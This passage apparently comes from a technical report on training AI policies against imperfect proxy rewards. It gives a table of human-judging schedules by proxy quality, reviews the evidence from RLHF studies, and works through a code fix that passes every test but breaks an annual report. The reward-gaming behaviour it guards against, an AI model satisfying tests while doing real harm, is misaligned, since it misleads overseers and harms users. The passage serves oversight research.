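| Good: about 0.9 or higher | Score every output | Judge a small random sample and some of the highest scorers in each round |
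| Middling: about 0.5 to 0.9 | Score most outputs, retrain often, and keep the policy close to its starting point | Judge larger samples, take the cases that routing selects, and mark errors in long answers |
| Poor: below about 0.5 | Do not train against it | Judge fewer outputs with more care, and use the results to build a better proxy |

The advice to keep judging new outputs has the best support. Christiano et al., Bai et al., and Lin et al. all found that it helped, although only Bai et al. tested it with human labels. Routing has improved reward models but remains untested during policy training. The evidence for checking the highest scorers comes from a single project that used experiment results. The advice to mark errors in long answers relies on the two timed studies of human raters.

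The cutoffs are inferred from the variance formula and from the share of proxy gains that is real, $\rho^2$. None of these experiments compared labeling schedules across proxies of different quality. The advice on poor proxies is also mostly inferred, though reward models trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons did produce little improvement. A developer could reasonably raise the cutoffs if mistakes would have serious consequences or if training will move the policy far from its starting point.

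For the invoice bug, a good test suite probably belongs in the first row. The tests can score every attempt, and a developer can open the repaired page for a random sample of fixes and for some that passed every test. A fix that breaks the annual report would be among those that passed. Rare harm to particular users needs a deliberate search among the people most likely to suffer it, even when the correlation is high.
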